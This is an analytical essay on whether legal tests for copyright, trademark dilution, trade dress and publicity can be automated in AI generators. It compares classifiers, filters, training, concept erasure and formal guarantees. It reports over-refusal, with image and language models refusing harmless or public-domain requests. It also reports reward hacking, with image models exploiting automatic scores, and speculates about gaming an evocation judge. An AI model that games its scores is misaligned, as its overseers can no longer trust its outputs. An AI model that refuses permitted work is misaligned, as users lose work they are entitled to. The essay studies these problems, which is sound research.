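Much of the technical research on copyright starts with attempts to extract training data from a model, and readers often take success as a sign of infringement. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue that this confuses memorization, a technical property, with infringement, a legal one. Researchers have got language models to repeat phone numbers and book titles, which copyright doesn't protect. But image models draw Mario in poses and scenes that match no known training picture, and those drawings can infringe because copyright protects the character.

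The people running these experiments also tend to write prompts that draw on the source material or resemble it. One group recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with other passages from the book. Getty got Stable Diffusion to generate its watermark with prompts that imitated the wording of its own captions.

Haviv and colleagues want researchers to examine outputs against legal criteria and to answer four questions:

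1. Is the output substantially similar to protected expression?
2. Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
3. Does it persist across different prompts?
4. Would similar outputs arise without access to the original work?

How much similarity counts as infringement depends on the work. An ordinary product photograph has "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copies. A novel with well-developed characters has "thick" protection, so a complete rewording can still infringe. This is a good argument against fixed cut-offs. *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), for example, counts part of a picture as substantially similar if its embedding scores above 0.85 for similarity to a copyrighted one. The same score could point to infringement of a cartoon character but not of a photograph of a vodka bottle.

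Haviv and colleagues write mainly about American copyright. Their approach of starting from the legal elements works just as well for the other tests, but it soon requires facts that no output contains, as their fourth question already does.

### What a program would need

A program needs a reference set to detect that a film recalls Coca-Cola. Governments have already built something similar for registered trademarks. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) reports that at least five governments have image search engines that use AI, and that the US trademark office has coded pictures by hand to train a system that classifies the designs in new applications. No such register exists for voices or for the unregistered look of a restaurant, and a law that protects everyone's voice would need a reference set that includes every voice.

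A developer could instead let owners supply the references. The detector in *AMCR* works this way because it was designed for an owner who has already found a suspicious picture. If a company used it to screen every output, each owner would in effect be defining their own rights. Coca-Cola, for example, would presumably have submitted its plain bottle, which the EU's General Court found was not distinctive. So a lawyer would have to check the submissions.

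The program also has to discard features that nobody owns. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, turned the three steps of *Computer Associates v. Altai* into instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. One copy of the model describes both pictures by composition, theme, colours and textures.
2. Another lists the elements that copyright leaves free, and what remains.
3. Three more score the similarity of what remains, read each other's scores and reasons, and revise their own for up to five rounds.
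4. A final copy weighs their views and gives a verdict.

CopyJudge was right on 75.7% of 4,000 pairs of pictures that people had graded for similarity. Only about 27% of the pairs seem to have counted as infringing, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right about 73% of the time. CopyJudge was right over 91% of the time on two small sets for which the researchers had chosen equal numbers of infringing and non-infringing pictures.

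They also tested the parts of the system separately on 200 pairs. Adding the legal steps to a single model raised its accuracy from 73.7% to 76.5%. Showing the model some pictures that people had already graded, without the legal steps, raised accuracy by the same amount and improved the F1 score more. One would expect this, since the graders were judging likeness and had no reason to set anything aside. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o filters as a judge would.

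Haviv and colleagues suggest that a feature is generic if it appears often across many works, and that a model trained on a huge collection can estimate that frequency. This should work for the plain mannequins in T-shirt advertisements. But pictures of Mario are also very common, and the researchers accept that popularity alone doesn't end a character's protection. A classifier that only counted appearances might treat Mario's red cap as a generic feature of video-game plumbers. It would also need to know whether the pictures came from many independent artists or from one company and its fans. The result can also depend on the date, because judges filter out standard features as of the alleged infringement, and a feature that was once original may have become standard by then.

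Then the developer has to decide whose recognition counts and how much is enough. The relevant audience is the American public for dilution, likely buyers for trade dress, an average European consumer for a cheese label, and someone who knows the source for pastiche. Migliore compares this last person to other imaginary figures in intellectual property law, such as the "informed user" of a design. A model judge is trained on more brands, faces and paintings than any shopper has seen, so it will recognise sources that the public would miss. This is a mistake in a dilution case but may be right for pastiche. A developer can instruct the judge to answer as an ordinary shopper would, but only a survey of shoppers can show whether it does.

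The remaining facts lie outside the output, but the generator's operator can still find out some of them. Fame is a fact about the source, so a lawyer could decide it once for each brand and record the answer in the reference set. The prompt may show what the user wanted and why, as when the cola company said it was launching a drink. The operator mostly can't know what will happen later, such as whether the user will publish the film, add a clear label, obtain a licence or take anyone's customers.

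To avoid this problem, Scharrenberg and Sun included only features that a reader could judge from short excerpts alone. But their test for lawful quotation includes whether the source had already been published, which the model could determine only if the excerpts mentioned publication or it recalled the book from its training.

### The six tests compared

| Test | A program could estimate | A survey or a lawyer must settle | The output doesn't show |
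|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution (US) | How closely the new sign resembles a famous mark | Whether the mark is a household name, and whether the public makes the association | Harm to the mark, intent, commercial use |
| Trade dress | Whether the listed features are present | What the look consists of, whether it identifies a maker, whether it is functional, whether buyers are confused | Where the product is sold, how carefully buyers choose, intent |
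| Right of publicity | How close a voice or face is to a recording or photograph | Whether the audience identifies the person, and whether the work is transformative | Consent, commercial use, deliberate imitation |
| Substantial similarity | How close the output is to a particular work | Which parts of that work are protected, and whether the output took too much of them | Whether the maker copied, and whether there was a licence |
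| Food-name evocation (EU) | Which registered names the words and pictures suggest | Whether an average consumer thinks directly of the protected product | Whether the producer is entitled to use the name |
| Pastiche (EU) | Which work the output evokes, and how far it differs | Whether someone who knows the work would recognise a dialogue with it | Harm to the market for the work |

The EU's test for protected food names would be the easiest to turn into a classifier. The EU keeps a register that could serve as the reference set, and producers can win without commissioning a survey or proving harm or intent. A model could examine a cheese label and name the protected cheeses it brings to mind. It would still have to decide whether a windmill on the label makes shoppers think of Manchego or only of Spain, and Spanish judges disagreed about that in the Manchego case.

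For dilution, a program can help assess recognition but not harm. Treating recognition as dilution would repeat the mistake that Beebe and colleagues found in most federal courts. Trade dress is even harder because a lawyer has to define the look before the program can search for it, and because confusion depends on labels and shops, which the program has no data on.

Substantial similarity seems suited to software because it compares two works, but the comparison counts only protected expression, and competent lawyers may disagree about what that is. Pastiche is a defence, so a program should test for it only after finding that the output contains protected elements from the source.

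### The cola film, test by test

For dilution, the program would compare the film's bottle with the Coca-Cola bottle in its reference set. The waist and ribs would probably be enough for a match, since Malarz and colleagues treat that shape as identifying the brand without a logo. A lawyer would already have recorded Coca-Cola as famous, and the prompt shows that the film is an advertisement. The program could report that the bottle recalls Coca-Cola's, but it can't estimate whether a cheerful film for another cola is likely to damage Coca-Cola, which would probably decide the American case.

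For trade dress, the program can list the features that match the registered shape, here the ribs and the waist. Whether buyers would be confused depends partly on the label that the company puts on the real bottle. The program could, however, use a control, as confusion surveys do, by generating the same film with an ordinary bottle and running the model judge on both versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge identifies Coca-Cola in 90 of 100 frames with the ribbed bottle and in 70 of 100 with the ordinary one. The brown drink would then account for most of those answers, and the shape for only 20 points. This test takes little effort and shows what affects the judge's answers, but it doesn't measure buyers' reactions.

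The jingle is the most serious problem under the right of publicity, because many listeners think they hear a star who had no part in it. Voice software could report a close match if it had the star's recordings. But the advertiser in *Midler* imitated the singer deliberately, whereas nobody asked for this star. Liability under the proposed NO FAKES Act would depend on what the publisher knew, so once the classifier had warned the cola company about the voice, the company would find it much harder to say that it didn't know.

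To test for substantial similarity, the program would search the illustrator's published drawings for the one closest to the street scene, perhaps her bakery at dusk. An embedding that responds to style would place the two close together because they have the same outlines and flat colours. A program that skipped the filtering step would then wrongly flag the scene as infringing.

The food-name test gives the right answer immediately, because "Coca-Cola" isn't on the register and the program has nothing to match.

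Pastiche would matter only if the scene had also taken the leaning houses from her bakery drawing. The program could then confirm that the scene evokes the drawing and differs from it, but a person who knows her work would have to judge whether the scene is in dialogue with the drawing.

The program would find three sources in one thirty-second film. In the United States, only the voice seems to support a strong legal claim, and even that claim depends on how the voice was produced.

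### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that one output in 1,000 breaks a rule, and that a classifier is right 95% of the time, both on the outputs that break the rule and on those that don't. For a million outputs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Doesn't break it | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

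Only 950 of the 50,900 flags are correct, or about one in 54. The classifier wrongly flags a small share of innocent outputs, but there are 999 of them for every real case. A person who spent a minute on each flag would need about 850 hours to check them all. The 95% assumption is also generous, since the best judge that Hoag and colleagues tested was right 67.7% of the time, on a set containing far more real cases.

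Reducing false alarms would greatly raise the share of correct flags, while catching the last 50 cases would hardly change it. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent output in 1,050. A second classifier, equally accurate and run only on the flagged outputs, would raise the share of correct flags to about 27% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In practice the two would probably share some mistakes, because both could wrongly flag a bottle that looks a little like Coca-Cola's.

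Model judges can find it very hard to tell lookalikes from the real character. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models on pictures of five characters, including Batman and Super Mario, mixed with pictures of similar figures that people had judged to be different characters. The models found nearly all the real characters, but often only 40 to 70% of their flags were correct. Without worked examples, the share of correct flags from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 ranged from 42% for Spider-Man to 64% for Super Mario. These percentages almost exactly match the share of real characters in each set, which suggests that Claude flagged nearly every picture. Newer models are better at reading images, but Hoag and colleagues found that they still tend to see a source too often.

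The same classifier would be much more useful for handling complaints. Suppose owners complain about 1,000 pictures and 300 of the complaints are justified. With 95% accuracy, the program would flag 285 of the justified complaints and 35 of the others, so 89% of its flags would be correct. The detector in *AMCR* was built for this situation. A company that screens every output would do better to use the flags for something that does little harm when a flag is wrong, such as telling the user that the bottle may remind people of Coca-Cola's, since the user knows whether they have a licence and what they plan to do with the film.

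### Filtering names or filtering outputs

A name filter avoids much of this arithmetic because it acts only on requests that mention a source. It misses sources that a user describes or recalls by accident. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, got Mario consistently from the two words "videogame, plumber". They tested the image generator Playground v2.5 on fifty characters. It produced about 60% of them when the prompt gave the name and about 48% when the prompt gave a 60-word description instead. Removing the name therefore reduced the number of recognisable characters by only about a fifth.

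The most effective short prompts were words that often appear beside a character's name in picture captions. Twenty such words produced more characters than the 60-word descriptions did. A developer could add them to the filter, but customers need ordinary words like "plumber" for other requests.

Name filters are also uneven. In Hoag and colleagues' test, the three models that were strictest overall refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or a fictional character, but almost none of the prompts about company logos.

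Filters on names block lawful requests too. A journalist may need a picture of a Nike shop, a comedian may want a handbag parody, and Coca-Cola's own agency may want a Coca-Cola advertisement. A filter that checks only names can't distinguish these requests from an attempt to pass off a copy. He et al. therefore score a system on both how rarely it produces a protected character and how well the picture shows what the user asked for. The second measure is needed because a system that refused every request would score perfectly on the first.

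An output classifier can catch the ribbed bottle that nobody mentioned. Depending on how its developers set it up, it can also block much more than the law prohibits. Malarz and colleagues argue for removing brands partly because companies dislike certain associations. They cite Apple's widely reported rule that villains may not use its products on screen, and show generated pictures of a hacker with an Apple computer, a burning Tesla, and Coca-Cola linked to obesity. Companies can put such rules in their contracts with film studios. But a cartoonist who connects a soft drink with obesity is commenting on the product, which the dilution statute specifically allows.

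Checking the prompt for names and classifying the output work better together. A name in the prompt is evidence of the user's intent that is unavailable to an output classifier, and a named source is also more likely to appear in the picture. A developer could use the name to choose which outputs to check most carefully, but base any refusal on the picture.

### Can a fixed threshold stand in for a legal standard?

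Several researchers doubt that any of this would count as applying the law. He and colleagues call a universal numerical definition of infringement legally infeasible, so they measure recognition instead. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that a simple formula is unlikely to capture substantial similarity across different works and genres. According to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), the tests for similarity and fair use are open-ended enough for courts to reach different results depending on which facts they stress.

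American courts don't share one test for substantial similarity. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022), an early attempt to quantify it, describes an "ordinary observer" test in the Second Circuit, versions of the extrinsic and intrinsic tests elsewhere, and abstraction and filtration for software. A program that followed American law would therefore need the court that would hear the dispute as an input.

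The 95% figure also assumes that each case has a correct answer. In *Sedlik*, two of the three appeal judges would have disagreed with the jury about the tattoo if precedent had allowed it. A developer training a classifier on that case would have to choose a label. Where courts disagree this much, a more accurate classifier is only one that agrees more often with whoever labelled the cases.

Some mathematical work leaves the difficult definitions to others. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) treats substantial similarity and the line between ideas and expression as functions that someone else supplies, because precise definitions are "perhaps impossible". This is reasonable in a proof, but a working filter needs the functions' actual values, so its developer has to supply them or let a model guess.

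Haviv and colleagues partly agree with these critics. They want researchers to use legal criteria to choose what they measure, but they say the results are signals for reducing risk and don't establish infringement. Similarly, Mukherjee and Chang say their statistical test measures the size of a difference, and they leave the legal conclusion to a court. This answers the critics well for research, but it helps less when a company's filter has to release or withhold each picture. That decision needs a threshold, which the company should call a business rule because no court has endorsed it.

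Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose an infringement test that does not use similarity. Under their test, an output infringes a work if the system could not have generated it without that work in its training data. This is close to the fourth question on Haviv and colleagues' list. Liang and Lu model a generator as a function that turns a collection of works into everything it could produce from them. If highly unusual human works are rare enough, the generator eventually stops depending on any single work as the collection grows, and the test no longer restricts it. If such works keep appearing often enough, the test can continue to restrict it.

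The definition fits the worry about imitation better than copyright does, because it could protect an illustrator whose style nobody else shares. It would work badly for Mario, because thousands of pictures of him would remain if a developer removed any one, so no single picture would be necessary. It is also hard to apply, since the only direct way to learn what a model could do without a work is to train another model without it. It has no bearing on dilution or the right of publicity, where a person can win without showing that the other side learned anything from them.

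The most troubling objection, which Burk raises in *Algorithmic Fair Use*, is that once companies adopt such filters, people may get used to whatever the algorithm permits, so that it gradually changes the standard it was meant to apply. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, part of Burk's doubt comes from American fair use being more open-ended than British law, which lists the permitted purposes. A list of conditions is easier to program, as the food-name test suggests, but the fourth condition in the EU's list for pastiche, a recognisable creative dialogue, is as open-ended as anything in fair use.

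Burk's concern applies especially to evocation, because so much of it is lawful and courts have set its limits in cases where people tested them. The Fourth Circuit could explain why the "Chewy Vuiton" dog toy didn't blur a famous mark because a company had made the toy and Louis Vuitton had sued. If an image generator had refused to draw it, the toy and the ruling would not exist, and the next designer would have learned only that such jokes aren't allowed.

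## Can a model be trained to keep its distance?

Suppose, using invented figures, that the cola company's prompt produces a bottle like Coca-Cola's in 60 of every 100 attempts. An output classifier could catch some of those 60 pictures, but the model would keep producing them at the same rate. Developers can lower that rate by using a training criterion to adjust the model's weights until perhaps 10 pictures in 100 show the ribbed, waisted bottle.

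Training also avoids many of the false flags that a classifier raises when real cases are rare. But a classifier's mistake blocks one picture for one user, and someone can review and release it. If a training criterion treats every ribbed bottle as Coca-Cola's, the model may stop drawing ribbed bottles, and there will be no list of blocked pictures where someone could notice the mistake.

### Teaching by example

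The most direct method is to show a model the answers its developers want. For a risky request, the preferred answer is a refusal in refusal training and a lawful alternative in redirection, like the stories ChatGPT now offers to people who ask for Stephen King.

Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won't*, trained language models to redirect in four steps:

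1. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on about 250 American fair use rulings.
2. With copyright lawyers they chose nine kinds of risky request, including fan fiction, detailed summaries and stylistic imitation, and used another model to write 9,000 prompts.
3. They generated two answers to each prompt, and lawyers marked the one they preferred.
4. They trained the model to favour the preferred answers, using a method called direct preference optimization.

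In the paper's simplified form, this method trains the model to increase the fraction *p* ÷ (*p* + *r*), where *p* is the model's probability of writing the preferred answer and *r* is its probability of writing the rejected one. If the model is three times as likely to write the rejected answer, the fraction is 1/4. Training pushes it towards 1. The full method also compares the model with its starting point, which limits how much the rest of its behaviour changes.

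The researchers compared redirection with *SHIELD* (2024), a system that mostly refuses. On Llama 3.1 8B, redirection cut a measure of wording shared with protected texts from 7.20 to 3.28, and SHIELD cut it to 2.06. Redirection scored much higher for usefulness, at 0.37 against 0.04 for SHIELD. The usefulness score evidently also falls when a model copies, because the untrained model answers freely but scored only 0.02.

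Shared wording also doesn't measure evocation. A new story in King's voice shares little wording with his novels even before training, so a low score wouldn't show that the redirected story had stopped reminding readers of him. The training examples are also legally odd, because a new story in an author's manner usually needs no fair use defence, so a model that learns from them to avoid stylistic imitation is following a business rule.

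### Grading two versions of one picture

Reinforcement learning trains a model with grades instead of example answers. The model makes several pictures for a prompt, a judge scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights so that pictures like the better ones become more likely. A judge using a rubric decides on each written criterion separately. *Lens* (2026), which trained an image model, gave GPT-4.1-mini the prompt, the picture and one criterion, and had it answer 1 or 0 without explanation. *WeLM-Image* (2026) had the judge compare all the pictures for a prompt together and give evidence for each decision. It weighted the decisions by importance and trained a smaller model to reproduce the scores quickly.

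Those rubrics reward pictures that match the request, and a request may include a style, so training on them would tend to make a model better at imitating a named painter. A rubric meant to discourage evocation also needs penalties.

In an invented example, a user requests a picture of a cold cola on a café table, with a street scene on the wall behind it. Version A shows the ribbed, waisted bottle. Its street scene has the leaning houses, the cat and the arrangement of coral and teal from the illustrator's bakery drawing, with a café in place of the bakery. Version B shows a ribbed bottle with straight sides, and a different street in the illustrator's thick outlines and flat colours.

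| Criterion | Taken from | Points | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture shows what the prompt asked for | The request | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| The judge, without seeing the prompt, names one famous brand, and no longer names it when an ordinary bottle replaces this one | Dilution and trade dress | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| The bottle has both features on the owner's list, ribs and waist | Trade dress | −2 | −2 | 0 |
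| A face matches a real person in the reference set | Right of publicity | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| The scene repeats the particular arrangement of one reference drawing, ignoring technique and stock elements | Substantial similarity | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | | | −4 | 4 |

If the model had produced only these two pictures, their average score would be 0, and training would make pictures like B more likely and pictures like A less likely. The rubric leaves out harm, buyers' confusion and consent, none of which can be seen in a picture.

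Version B keeps the illustrator's style and loses no points, because the penalties follow the law. A company that wants to protect living artists' styles would have to add a row, which might take off 2 points when software places the picture closer to the illustrator's work than to that of others in her genre. B would then score 2, and the company would be discouraging something that courts usually allow.

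Parody also needs its own row, since a cartoon that mocks Coca-Cola has to show the bottle. The developers could cancel the brand penalties when the judge finds that the picture comments on the brand. But a model in training might then learn to add a weak joke to every picture of a bottle, since the joke would be worth 5 points.

### Pleasing the judge

Models in training do find such shortcuts, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro with several automatic scores, one at a time. One predicted which picture people would like, another used an object detector, and a third used a vision-language model to check the picture against the prompt.

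Each score improved when the researchers trained on it, but other measures of quality got worse. The model trained for popularity made gaudy, oversaturated pictures, and the one trained on the object detector's score made simpler scenes. All of the models drew distortions, such as warped tennis rackets and people with extra limbs. Combining two scores helped only partly.

This happened because the scores barely reflected such faults. The researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one undistorted and one distorted. The popularity score favoured the undistorted picture 53% of the time, barely above chance, and the best existing score did so 68% of the time. The researchers then built a distortion score from about 200 examples, and it reached 80%. On a separate test, adding it to the popularity score raised the realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the beauty rating from 0.61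 to 0.55.

A judge of evocation would probably be easier to exploit. The best judge that Hoag and colleagues tested flagged nearly half of the pictures that lacked the intended source, so a model trained against it would lose points for many ordinary pictures. The model could regain them by drawing bottles so strange that the judge names no brand, even if shoppers would still think of one. Developers would need to test the finished model's pictures on people, or at least with a judge they didn't use in training.

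### Erasing a source

Concept erasure, which Malarz and colleagues tested on brands, can also target a painter's style, such as Van Gogh's. One early method, ESD, trains the model to steer its output away from what the painter's name would have produced. Other methods map the name to a neutral phrase or suppress the parts of the network that respond to it.

Celebrities are much easier to erase than styles. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) took sixteen components from a model after an erasure and put them one at a time into the original model, to measure how much of the erasure each caused. They did this for more than seventy targets each among celebrities, ordinary objects and artists' styles. The most influential component accounted for 72% of the total effect for celebrities, 26% for objects and 21% for styles. This fits the results of *Orthogonal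 Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), whose method erased up to 100 celebrities at once with little damage to other people's likenesses.

Because a style is spread through the network, removing it does damage in unexpected places. After each erasure, Zhang and colleagues measured the damage to 24 other concepts, eight closely related to the target, eight moderately related and eight remote. When they erased a style, 34.5% of the damage fell on the closest group and 32.5% on the most remote, close to the equal thirds expected if relatedness made no difference. For objects the shares were 39.4% and 29.4%. The difference between styles and objects is modest, but it matters in practice because developers usually protect a short list of neighbouring concepts, and much of the damage from erasing a style falls outside that list.

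The damage to other artists' styles can be severe. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports a test on 200 artists, 100 of whom were meant to be erased. After ESD, pictures matched the names of the erased artists with a score of 19.66 and the names of the others with a score of 19.55, so the method had harmed both groups about equally. Newer methods are more precise. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports how far pictures in other painters' styles shifted after an erasure, where lower is better. After its own method erased Van Gogh, the shift was 4.80 for Caravaggio and 2.44 for Monet. Simply telling the generator to avoid Picasso removed more of Picasso than the paper's method did, but several other painters shifted by more than 90.

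Zhang and colleagues propose CAPE, a method that intervenes while the model generates an image and leaves its weights unchanged. CAPE generates the requested subject in the protected style, another subject in the same style, and the requested subject in a different style. It looks for patterns that persist when the subject changes but not when the style changes, and dampens them. The table compares CAPE with some erasure methods on seven artists.

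| Method | Change in overall style | Change in texture | Requested objects still recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 0.137 | 0.057 | 95.9% |
| ESD-x | 0.366 | 0.097 | 93.4% |
| MACE | 0.274 | 0.108 | 97.3% |
| CAPE | 0.248 | 0.149 | 97.5% |

CAPE changed texture the most and kept slightly more of the objects than MACE, but ESD-x and MACE changed the overall style more. The test used only three prompts per artist. In separate examples, CAPE also suppressed Van Gogh's style when the prompt described his brushwork without naming him, a prompt that a name filter missed. CAPE still has to start from a protected style, so it is unclear what would trigger it in the cola film, where nobody asked for the illustrator.

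*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tests for side effects more widely than most erasure studies. It checks whether erasing a concept harms related concepts, whether the erased concept returns under another description, and whether its attributes appear on other things. It found significant problems with existing methods, but it covers only objects and properties such as colour and size.

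### A vocabulary without brand names

A developer can also limit what people can ask for. *DOGS* (Zou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a logo system that never passes the user's own words to the image generator. The system treats a logo as a set of choices about subject, lettering, layout, colour and the relations between parts. The researchers took the possible choices from 61,263 existing logos, which gave a vocabulary of 3,312 design elements and no brand names. If a user types "Nike", the system drops the word because the vocabulary has no entry for it. A small network fills in the missing choices, a template turns them into a prompt, and an unmodified generator draws the logo.

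The researchers trained the small network with a reward that averages recognisability, beauty and originality. Half of the originality score is 1 minus the new logo's similarity to the closest logo in the collection. The other half is higher when the chosen elements rarely appear together. If the similarity is 0.85 and the combination scores 0.7 for rarity, originality is (0.15 + 0.7) ÷ 2, or 0.425. The network learns to produce designs in proportion to their reward, so it makes many good designs instead of repeating the best one.

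To test for imitation, the researchers measured how similar each output was to the target brand's real logo and subtracted its similarity to the logo of another brand chosen at random. They used 100 brands and two generators, SDXL-Lightning and FLUX.1-schnell.

| The prompt | SDXL, user's words | SDXL, DOGS | FLUX, user's words | FLUX, DOGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the brand | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
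| Describes the company | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Describes the design | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Quality fell slightly. On FLUX, DOGS scored 4.81 out of 10 for beauty, against 4.96 for the user's own words. A rival method did better in one comparison, the design descriptions on SDXL, with a score of 0.01.

Zou and colleagues don't report these figures for a version without the originality reward, so the closed vocabulary may account for the whole improvement. The measure also compares each logo only with the brand the prompt was meant to evoke, so it would miss a resemblance to another company's logo. A closed vocabulary would help less with the cola film, because ordinary design terms such as "ribbed", "waisted" and "brown" together describe a famous bottle, and it would be useless to Coca-Cola's own agency.

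### What a guarantee would cover

None of these methods sets a limit on how often a resemblance will occur. In 2023, Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed such a limit, called near access-freeness. It compares a model with a "safe" model that had no access to a particular work. For every prompt, the model's probability of producing any given output must be at most 2^*k* times the safe model's. If the safe model would produce something substantially similar to the work once in a billion attempts, then with *k* = 10 the real model would do so at most about once in a million, since 2^10 is 1,024.

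To build such a model, they split the training data in two, train a model on each half, and give each output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a novel is in only one half, the model trained on the other half keeps the probability of copying it low. This fails if the other half contains a pirated copy or long extracts.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) presents a practical version for text. It combines a powerful language model with a small one trained on openly licensed text, and sets a budget for how far each next word can stray from the small model's predictions. A prompt that looks like the opening of a memorised book uses up part of the budget in advance. In tests on sixteen novels, the method removed at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama 3.1 70B and the small model. At that setting it scored 0.53 for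 factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 0.09 and 3.0 for the small model alone, and ran about 1.1 times slower than Llama. The copying tests counted shared wording.

A limit of this kind works well against long exact passages, which a safe model would almost never write by chance, but poorly against evocation. A safe model can easily produce a waisted bottle or a sinister small town, and a limit of a thousand times a fairly high probability rules nothing out. Alkhatib and colleagues got recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader from CommonCanvas, which would be a natural choice of safe model because it was trained on openly licensed pictures.

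Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* shows that near access-freeness can permit even exact copying. One proof applies the two-model construction to a training method that stores every work under its ideas. A user who types only the ideas of a Dr. Seuss book, which copyright doesn't protect, then gets the book. In another proof, each answer reveals a little of the training data, and a user who asks enough questions recovers all of it. Cohen designed these models to fail, and accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many ordinary settings.

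His alternative protects users who would not have copied anyway. It borrows the idea of a clean room, in which engineers write a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. The definition has three parts:

1. Remove a copyrighted work, and everything derived from it, from the training data, and train the model on the rest.
2. Let a person use that model. If their chance of producing something substantially similar to the work is at most β, whichever work was removed, call them β-blameless.
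3. The training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless person has at most a κ chance of copying any work when using the real model.

Cohen proves that differential privacy, a training technique that limits how far any single example can affect the model, meets this definition if the data are "golden", meaning that no more than one item derives from any copyrighted work. The risk κ is then roughly e^ε × *N* × β, where ε is the privacy limit and *N* is the number of copyrighted works behind the data. With ε = 5 and *N* = 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million, so keeping the risk to one in ten would require a β of about three in a billion. (The paper's own example gives a β of one in a million for these values, which is too high for its formula.) Cohen thinks that golden collections of tens of thousands of items are feasible, but calls one large enough to train a major model from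 scratch "hopeless". He also admits that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless.

Because Cohen leaves the definitions of substantial similarity and ideas to others, a company could replace "substantially similar to" with "reminds people of", and the theorem would still hold, but its conditions would be almost impossible to meet. A golden collection could include only one of the illustrator's drawings, since they all recall her. Many careful people would fail the blamelessness test, because a bottle or a plumber can recall a famous one even when it is created in a clean room.

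### Lawful requests and obscure sources

Models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, in nine categories including copyright, and on genuinely harmful prompts. The rank correlation between safety and wrongful refusal was 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. Rewriting the harmless prompts got more of them accepted but often changed what the user had asked for.

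Some of this caution comes from the product rather than the image model. When the researchers gave DALL-E 3 harmless prompts about individuals' privacy, it refused 7.5% through its developer interface and 88% through ChatGPT. A company whose rule against evocation blocks too many parodies may therefore be able to relax the rule without retraining the model.

*SHIELD* also found that language models sometimes refused to provide public-domain texts while reproducing protected ones. Sharma and colleagues try to avoid this by having their system search the web for a work's copyright status and use the specially trained model only if the work appears to be protected. The search would help with a request for the text of *Great Expectations* but not with a request to write in Dickens's manner.

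Fame also affects who benefits. Hoag and colleagues found that fourteen image models refused prompts about well-known sources only 1.2 times as often as prompts about less-known ones, but produced recognisable pictures of the well-known ones 1.7 times as often. The second gap may be partly due to the judge, which may recognise famous faces and logos more easily.

In reinforcement learning, the judge can take off points only for sources it can name or find in its reference set, so the model could learn to raise its score by moving from a famous look to an obscure one that belongs to somebody else. Dilution law also favours household names, so this bias may be acceptable for brands. But copyright gives an unknown illustrator the same rights in a drawing as it gives Disney, and the sample rubric would protect her only if someone had added her bakery drawing to the reference set. Van Gogh is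 a standard target in research on erasing styles, although he died in 1890 and anyone may copy his paintings.
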